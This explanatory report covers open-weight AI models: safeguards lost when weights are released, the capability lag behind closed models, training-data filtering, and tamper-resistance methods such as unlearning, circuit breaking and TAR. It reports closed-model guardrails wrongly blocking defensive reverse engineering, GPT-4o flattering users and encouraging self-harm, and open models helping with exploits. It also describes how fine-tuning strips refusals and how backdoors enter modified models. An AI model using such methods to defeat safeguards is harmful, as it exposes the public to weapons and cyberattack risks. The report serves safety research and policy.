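# Training and Monitoring Open-Weight AI Models, and the Limits of Assuring Their Safety

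## What does a developer give up by releasing a model's weights?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). A developer may publish a model's weights but keep the training data and code to itself, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

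Open-weight and closed models are trained in much the same way, but they differ in who holds the weights. Much of what AI companies do to keep their models safe can be done only by someone who holds the weights.

### What the file contains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text as tokens (chunks about the size of a word or part of one), uses the weights in a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities.

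In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns facts, languages and skills by predicting what comes next in trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers have a hard time removing it afterwards. So a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may well still contain the explanation, stored in the same weights as its learned tendency to refuse.

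Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts, for instance. The process is mechanically the same as the developer's post-training, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that it takes little data and computing power compared with the original training. Anyone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to extend the developer's post-training or to work against it.

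### Degrees of access

There are several levels of access between fully closed and fully open. A monitored service is at the closed end, and its operator can watch traffic, limit how much each user sends, and block people. Some developers add hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains and serves a private variant without releasing the weights. This gives up more control than it seems to. Several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite on stripping a model's safeguards by fine-tuning used this kind of service.

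With a gated download, the developer hands over the file only to applicants who identify themselves or accept a licence. It can turn people away at the gate, but past that point it has only the licence to rely on. With open weights there is no gate, though there may still be a licence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as open weights with restricted use and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. The restriction is a legal one, and the file runs just as well for somebody who ignores it. A full release adds the training data and code, which lets outsiders study how the model came about or try to repeat the training. Once the weights are out, that last step costs the developer little further control over the model itself. (Developers can also widen access one stop at a time, a practice known as staged release.)

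Anyone who downloads the weights also needs the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory and require at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each. At the original two bytes per parameter, they take up 810 gigabytes and require eleven processors, or twelve for the longest inputs, which raises the cost to about $300,000, excluding servers.

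Most people do not have that hardware, but they can rent it from a cloud company or use a smaller model. A cut-down version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. Hardware requirements therefore do little more than slow the spread of a capability and, for the largest models, limit who can run them privately.

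### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write working attack code for use against a hospital's network.

On a closed service, a user needs an account, so the developer can check who they are and what the account has done before. An input filter, often a separate guard model, checks the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because post-training taught it to. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The service logs the exchange, so staff can spot patterns that aren't visible in any single message, and the developer can then close the account. Any of these steps can fail, and people do find prompts (jailbreaks) that get past refusals and filters on closed models, but each later step gives the developer another chance to notice.

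Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request into a private copy.

| Step | In the downloaded copy | What the new operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Absent | Add one, if other people use the copy |
| Input filter | Absent, or available as a separate program | Install it or leave it off |
| Model refusal | Present in the weights, if the developer trained it in | Keep it, strengthen it or train it away |
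| Output filter | Absent, or available as a separate program | Install it or leave it off |
| Logging | Absent | Keep logs, which the developer never sees |
| Account ban | Absent | Ban its own users; the developer cannot ban the operator |

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into those inside the model, those around it, and procedures. Of the six steps in the table, only the refusal is inside the model.

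How much this matters depends on who operates the model. A company that runs an open model for its customers has its own reasons to install filters and keep logs, and AISI considers filters shipped alongside a model useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. An inference host, meaning a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access, can rebuild nearly all the controls around a closed model. A cloud company that rents out the hardware can at least close a customer's account. But someone who wants the attack code and runs the model on their own machine can leave out every control except the model's refusal.

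Much therefore depends on the refusal, and recent evidence about it is not encouraging. In 2026, AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on offensive computer security tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the testing as largely unimpeded by safeguards. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the refusals did not hold. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objection.

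Refusals are hard to judge in security because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models, used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI agents. Guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

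### Modification, visibility and recall

The missing steps in the table come down to three changes in the developer's position, and each of them is also something users want.

Both closed and open models can be jailbroken, but anyone with the weights can also make lasting changes to the model itself. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes unintentionally brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. People also often remove safeguards deliberately. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only increase the effort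 required.

Modifications to a released model can also accumulate. One group publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third compresses the result and a fourth builds a product on it, perhaps in four different countries. Any of them could introduce a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), and each additional group makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a harm.

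Once a model's weights are released, nobody can see all the ways it is used. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. It could do this because those conversations had passed through its own systems. The developer of an open model cannot see how private copies are used, and neither can researchers who want to know how much harm or good the model does. This also gives users privacy. A hospital can run an open model on patient records without sending data to anyone else, and AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights.

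A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. They do not claim that gpt-oss has a fault like GPT-4o's. If somebody found one, OpenAI could publish a corrected model and take down the old one, but every existing copy would go on working.

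Taking a model down still helps. AISI points out that halting downloads slows the spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. This works best on people who want the fix, since anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. Permanence also has a benefit for businesses that build on an open model, because they know that no provider will change or retire it.

### How far behind are open models?

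Open models trail the best closed models by only months on most measures, so the irreversibility of releasing them is a bigger worry than it would be if they were weak.

The gap is usually expressed as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. Epoch AI calculates the lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are not very precise. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026 and scored 151.6 and 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

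AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only offensive cyber ability. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a whole attack by itself. On a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it. From these results, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

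The ranges are the weaker half of this evidence because there are few of them and they lack active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warns against applying its cyber figure to other abilities, and other tests suggest the warning is sound. On an Epoch test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still found it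 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Newer figures do not settle whether the gap is closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Because its tests differ from those behind AISI's July estimate, this does not show that the gap has widened since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and found that several flagship open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind on the day their weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. All of these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have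 had the capability in-house for some time before that.

How far open-weight models trail the leader depends a good deal on the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Open models may have done well on public tests partly because their training data contained similar questions. But the company changed several of the tasks at the same time, so the result cannot separate that explanation from a real weakness on the new tasks. The 12-point figure was also for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot did not release until eight days later. Until then, the best downloadable models were 26 points behind.

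The lag may well grow. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and a trade-press article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, relays a forecast of a nine-month lag. It cites tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and better defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For some abilities, that time has already passed. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

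## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out during training?

Post-training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so some developers try to stop a model from learning it by removing documents on chosen subjects from the training data, which is called data filtering. In one detailed public experiment, small models trained without certain biology papers did little better than guessing on some tests of the subject. The effect also survived far more retraining than earlier safeguards had. However, the models could still use the same facts when someone put them in a prompt.

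Companies have since applied the idea to hacking skills, in much larger models and with much less public evidence about how well it works.

### Ignorance compared with refusal

Suppose a model has learned from a few hundred papers on how a virus spreads between hosts. Someone who fine-tunes away its refusals doesn't have to teach it any virology. They only have to change when it answers, which takes little training. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.)

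If those papers were never in the training data, removing the model's refusals exposes much less. Anyone who wants the capability has to find the papers, prepare them and train the model on them, and may need some expertise to know which papers matter.

This reasoning holds only if filtering out the documents also keeps the knowledge out of the model, and it may not. The filter may miss too many documents, or the model may work out the missing facts from the ordinary chemistry and biology it did learn. The second problem should get worse as models get better at reasoning, and a developer can't fix it with more filtering without also removing the general science that makes the model useful.

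### How the filter works

O’Brien and colleagues, who come from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, built a filter with a cheap first stage that checks every document and a more careful second stage that reads only what the first one flags. It works like this:

1. **Keyword blocklist.** The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The finished list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the same work. A program looks for these terms in each training document and flags any document that contains at least two.
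2. **Classifier.** A small model that sorts texts, ModernBERT-Large, reads the flagged documents. The team had trained it on 198,184 examples, including sensitive papers and ordinary biology papers labelled by experts. It estimates how likely each document is to be of the sensitive kind.
3. **Removal.** If the estimate is above a set threshold, the document goes. Otherwise it stays.
4. **Replacement.** Removing these documents would leave the training data with less science than before. The team therefore fills the gaps with documents that contain blocked terms but that the classifier has approved.

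The classifier helps because keywords alone would also flag harmless text. Advice about covering your cough, for example, may well mention pathogens but would not help anyone build a weapon.

The team used all four steps only in the final stage of training, known as annealing or mid-training, which is a shorter run on higher-quality text. Of every 1,000 documents in that stage, the blocklist passed about 906 and flagged about 94. The classifier then removed about 50 of the flagged documents and restored about 44. Approved documents replaced the ones removed.

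In the much longer first stage, the team discarded every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The team also trained a second set of models without the classifier in either stage. It called this filtering method the strong filter and the one with the classifier the weak filter, although the two differ only at the end of training.

| Version | Documents removed in the first stage | Documents removed in the final stage |
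|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

These figures imply a lot of over-filtering. In the final stage, the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents to be harmless. If the first stage was similar, nearly half of the documents the blocklist removed there were harmless too. The team chose to over-filter because it was more concerned about missing a sensitive document than about losing a harmless one.

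The filtering classifier used only about 0.83% as much computation as training, and the complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. Before training starts, however, a developer has to decide what to remove. If it later discovers a dangerous subject that it forgot to filter, it must retrain the model or use a method that works after training.

### What filtering changed

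To find out what filtering does, the team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with 500 billion in the first stage and 50 billion in the final stage. The filtered models repeated a little of their data so that they saw as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Architecture and settings were also the same, so any difference in scores should come from the data.

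Outside researchers can rarely afford an experiment like this. EleutherAI adds that companies that can afford it have reasons, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, to keep the details of their pretraining private.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. They cover knowledge that someone would need before attempting dangerous biological work but that is fairly harmless in itself. Researchers can therefore publish the questions and results without publishing anything hazardous, but a low score is only indirect evidence that a model would be useless to an attacker. The team trained its unfiltered model just long enough to answer about half the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

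Multiple-choice questions can also reward a model for spotting patterns in the wording of the options. The team therefore used a version of the test that makes such shortcuts harder, along with a separate fill-in-the-blank version. On the fill-in version, filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. On multiple choice they scored below the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking brought scores down further. (Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to a forbidden subject.)

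O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no overall loss outside biology on four general tests of knowledge and language. But EleutherAI says the strong filter caused small losses on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects. It considers the weak filter better because it brought biology scores close to chance without a notable loss of other knowledge.

EleutherAI was surprised that removing roughly a tenth of the data had so little effect, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for a general-purpose model. A vaccine laboratory might disagree, because any lost knowledge is most likely to be in biology, which the claim of no overall loss excludes.

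### Resistance to retraining

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the sensitive biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The test questions came from the same papers, so the training was well matched to the test.

All the models improved. The filtered ones regained some knowledge but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's score, which is what EleutherAI means when it calls filtering tamper-resistant. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to hold up against an unlimited amount of good training data. The model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same treatment.

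The result was even clearer when the team trained the models further on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the text had nothing to do with biological weapons, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is an advantage for an open-weight model, since users can otherwise damage its safeguards by accident.

The filtered models were less resistant to direct changes to their activations on the multiple-choice test, but the same changes failed on the fill-in test. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the changes brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than recovering biological knowledge.

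Ten thousand steps is more than ten times what earlier post-training methods withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues say it is still not very much. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to about one for every 1,800 tokens in the original training. Anyone able to run the first hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to make. From this they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble than a proxy like WMDP. But nobody knows how carefully such a dataset must be prepared for fine-tuning on it to work. A budget of tens of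 thousands of dollars would probably deter a lone amateur, but it wouldn't deter a government.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model can use information that it never learned in training. It can answer questions about a scientific paper that a user pastes into the prompt, and if it is connected to a search tool, it can fetch the paper on its own. Filtering the training data has no effect on either source.

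O'Brien and colleagues measured how much this matters by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the sensitive papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but easy with it. The team then gave the questions to the models with and without the abstracts.

The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model lowered scores even when the answer was in the prompt, so the two methods seem to complement each other. But no defence the team tried, including this combination, withstood fine-tuning and access to the abstracts together.

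The test was easier than a real search, which turns up irrelevant and contradictory material, because each abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading. It also required little beyond reading comprehension. Planning months of laboratory work from a stack of papers is much harder. A model that never learned the background might do it badly even with every paper available, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether it would.

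The value of keeping facts out of the weights depends partly on what else the model can do. A current model can search for papers, compare them, write code and work for hours, so it might give a lot of help even to someone who already has every document they need. The argument that a model adds little for someone who can find and read the right paper was more convincing when people used models mainly to answer questions.

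Developers of closed models can make use of the same weakness. EleutherAI suggests that a company could filter sensitive biology out of a model's training data and then connect the model to a database on the subject for trusted users only. With an open-weight model, whoever runs a copy decides which databases to connect.

### Does it work in larger models?

The *Deep Ignorance* models all had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, is about 400 times as large. The experimental models also handled only text, and the team never trained them to follow instructions. A larger model might piece together a missing fact from related material that a small one couldn't use. It might also need fewer examples to learn from the sensitive documents that slip through. Filtering might still work just as well on a larger model, but the experiment can't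 show whether it does, because it tested only one model size.

Results from companies are mixed. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and reportedly found that this did not work well, while Anthropic has reported positive results with a method different from EleutherAI's. The OpenAI result is a reason for caution, but it is hard to learn much from. EleutherAI notes that developers who mention filtering, including OpenAI, do not report how they filter, how much they remove, or precisely how much difference it made. OpenAI's filter may have let too much through, or gpt-oss may have been capable enough to fill in what was removed. A better filter would help in the first case but might not in the second.

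### Facts and tendencies

How well filtering works also seems to depend on what a developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025), that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the Maini study and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

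Both earlier studies suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. For instance, a model that has seen plenty of abuse might learn to recognise it, and safety training could build on that. If this were true of every subject, filtering out biology should have backfired too.

O'Brien and colleagues think the explanation applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A particular laboratory technique may appear in only a small fraction of the training documents, and a model trained on none of them is unlikely to produce the right details. Rudeness doesn't depend on such details, because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and what it has learned about people, both of which are spread across nearly all the training documents. Likewise, the tendency to comply with harmful requests is close to the general tendency to do what users ask, which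 developers deliberately train into models.

This account is plausible, but its proponents call it speculation, and it rests on comparing studies that used different models and tests. It suggests that filtering is more promising for specialised subjects, where the sensitive facts appear in few documents and have few other uses.

### Cyber skills

Hacking knowledge is harder to keep out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model's developer cannot remove every document about how software fails without removing much of what a programmer needs. Finding a flaw is also the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

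Moonshot tried to keep hacking knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data while keeping general coding skills, The Indian Express reports. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed this material from the mid-training data and from the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot said that vulnerability research had ended up in both without being a deliberate goal.

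Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. It used its own test, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment and which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* identifies as xdev-bench-hard. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. The measures therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. K3.1 Pro also scored higher than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the figures when Moonshot announced them. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque*, the company acknowledged that the model can still identify security flaws.

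This effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because of how Moonshot built the model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training the existing Kimi K3 further, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The new model therefore started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had, and filtering the later stages could only limit what further training added.

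K3 already had a fair amount of knowledge about cyberattacks. AISI and CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, and NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that it reached step 17 on average. That was well behind the most cyber-capable American models, which averaged 28.5, but K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same set of preliminary tests. These results can't show how K3.1 Pro would perform, with or without filtering.

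IT之家 also published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with other models. The table below shows its security scores alongside results from one test of general command-line work.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| ExploitBench (security) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 | – | 54.4 |
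| ExploitGym (security) | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 | – | 15.0 |
| xdev-bench-hard (security, Moonshot's own) | 81.0 | – | – | 85.7 | 57.1 |

K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on the general test but trails it by 14 to 16 points on the first two security tests. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had reduced hacking skills and spared the rest, but it is weak evidence because the companies may have put different amounts of effort into security. Comparing the general coding scores of Moonshot's two versions would be a better test of how much filtering weakens other skills.

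Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scores 85.7 on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the measures, but the released version falls short of it. So on this one test, the filtering seems to have kept K3.1 Pro from raising the best open-weight score in the table. The filtering did not make the model poor at hacking, but Moonshot's stated aim didn't require that.

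### Could the hacking skills return?

Moonshot's two scores describe the model before anyone else has changed it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company has since published the weights on Hugging Face. According to Metro Libre, the licence lets anyone modify and fine-tune the model, with conditions only for large commercial users.

To test how easily the skills return, researchers would need to run something like the *Deep Ignorance* experiment again, retraining both versions on the same material and measuring how long the gap between them lasts. There are reasons to expect less resistance to retraining than O'Brien and colleagues found. K3.1 Pro has kept its coding ability and whatever it inherited from K3, so it would have less to learn. Data may also be less of an obstacle in computer security than in biology, because a computer can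 often check whether an exploit works, while judging a biology answer takes an expert or an experiment.

The model's size would make retraining it difficult whether or not Moonshot had filtered anything. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and retraining a model generally takes more memory than running it.

### Tencent's defensive data

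Tencent tried to select computer security material by purpose when training its Hy4 model, released in November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company included only defensive material, such as how to find software flaws and help fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. A shorter version of the story in The Straits Times lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the excluded subjects.

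Defenders use several of those skills too. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and investigators reverse-engineer malicious software to find out what it did. Hugging Face needed to do that after its break-in, and used open-weight models because closed ones refused. A model trained on Tencent's defensive data might agree to help but do the work less well.

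What Tencent kept is useful to attackers, because a model that can find a flaw and write a fix has already located what an attacker wants to exploit. GLM-5.3 built exploits from public Firefox fixes, which shows that the step from fix to exploit can be small for a capable model. How large that step would be for Hy4 depends on what it learned from general programming data, which Tencent could hardly do without.

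Tencent says its own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get around protections, and that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that Hy4 knows a good deal about biology but is less able than some of the most advanced models to design open-ended experiments. These are the company's own conclusions, and unlike Moonshot's figures, they don't include a comparison with an unfiltered version, so they can't show how much of the result is due to filtering.

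When Tencent launched Hy4, it said it would publish the weights and a report on its safety tests later. The weights of an early version are available on Tencent's Hugging Face page for that model, *Hy4 Preview*. The claims about defensive data concern the November release and may not hold for the preview.

Other Chinese companies have been cautious in different ways. Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard (November 2026) that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent and Alibaba both acted that month after the government proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools, so concern about misuse may not be the only motive. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

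### Removing less than a whole document

Some of the trouble with cyber data comes from filtering whole documents. A long programming manual may contain one paragraph on exploiting a flaw, and the filter must keep or discard the entire manual. A finer filter would work on individual tokens, so the developer could train on the rest of the manual and either hide the dangerous passage or skip it when adjusting the weights. That would save more harmless text, provided that the developer can label passages accurately across billions of documents, but a capable model might guess the missing content from the surrounding text.

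Developers could instead let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to one group of parameters. The developer would steer what the model learns from labelled documents into that group, then delete the group before publishing the weights. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users, so one training run would yield both versions. But some labels will be wrong, and related knowledge will turn up in unlabelled text, so part of the dangerous material could end up in the remaining parameters. The developer would also have to get the deletion right before release, because anyone who downloaded the complete model would keep it.

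## Can a model be trained to resist later tampering?

A developer has to filter its data before training starts. If the model already exists, or needs to keep most of what a filter would remove, the developer can still try to train in a safeguard that survives when somebody else changes the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods in the past few years, and some make tampering slower or less reliable. But none has held up in a broad independent test, and the most promising one in the widest such test also made the model much worse at answering ordinary questions.

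### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers typically teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusting its weights until refusing becomes the more likely answer. They may also show it two answers to the same request and train it to favour the refusal.

Anyone with the weights can reverse a model's refusal training by fine-tuning it again on harmful requests paired with answers. This takes very little training because the model can already produce the answers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten such pairs were enough.

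Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe, though by less than harmful data did. A plausible reason is that such datasets contain almost no refusals. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts, for example, the training rewards the model only for answering.

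A safeguard has to meet a different standard for the law firm than for a deliberate attacker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes average-case safety (whether an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident) from worst-case security (whether any adversary can remove it). A defence could protect the law firm and still fail against a deliberate attacker.

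### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the forbidden subject and a "retain set" of text on other subjects. The simplest methods train the model to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well. Others, such as RMU, push the activations that the forget set produces towards random noise, so that later layers get no useful information from them.

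Fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of unlearning, even when the unlearning at first looks very effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied an unlearning method called LLMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 70.5% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, its score averaged 61.3%. In one attack studied closely, the model's predictions on the forbidden subject largely recovered in under 20 steps.

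Twenty steps are too few to teach a model virology, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues likewise find that unlearning methods generally often leave the information in a form that is easy to recover.

Circuit breaking also disrupts activations, but it usually targets harmful answers in general and leaves the model's knowledge intact. In one version, representation rerouting, the developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful material become orthogonal to the original ones, pointing in an unrelated direction. The model then tends to break down when it starts to produce a harmful answer. Its activations on harmless text should stay about the same.

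Circuit breaking does this with little effect on ordinary use. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the treated model scored 8.0 on a test of conversation, against 8.1 for the same model with only its normal refusal training. But after five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the normal model. So circuit breaking gave no visible protection once someone had tampered with the weights. *Deep Ignorance* similarly found that further training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo it.

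Some researchers have instead tried teaching the model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that an attacker gets instructions that don't work. Casper and colleagues report that current methods generalise unreliably and can change other beliefs that the developer meant to leave alone.

### Training against simulated attacks

Unlearning and circuit breaking make a model safer at release, but neither prepares it for later tampering. A developer can prepare the model by attacking it first. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy to bring the harmful behaviour back, measures how well that worked, and changes the original so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this process many times.

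Tamirisa and colleagues call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. In symbols, TAR searches for the weights θ that

minimise L_retain(θ) + λ · E_a[L_TR(a(θ))]

- **a** is a simulated attack, and a(θ) is the set of weights that the attack leaves behind.
- **L_TR(a(θ))** is a penalty for harmful ability that returns after the attack.
- **E_a** means the average over all the attacks in the developer's collection.
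- **L_retain(θ)** is a penalty for losing useful ability. It rises when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its activations on that text drift from where they started.
- **λ** sets how much weight resistance gets compared with usefulness.

L_TR applies to a(θ), the attacked model, while ordinary refusal training optimizes only for safety at θ, before any attack. A safeguard that disappears under attack therefore does not reduce L_TR.

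Raising λ makes a model more resistant to tampering but less capable in general. When Tamirisa and colleagues increased λ from 1 to 4, the average biosecurity score after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but the general knowledge score also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

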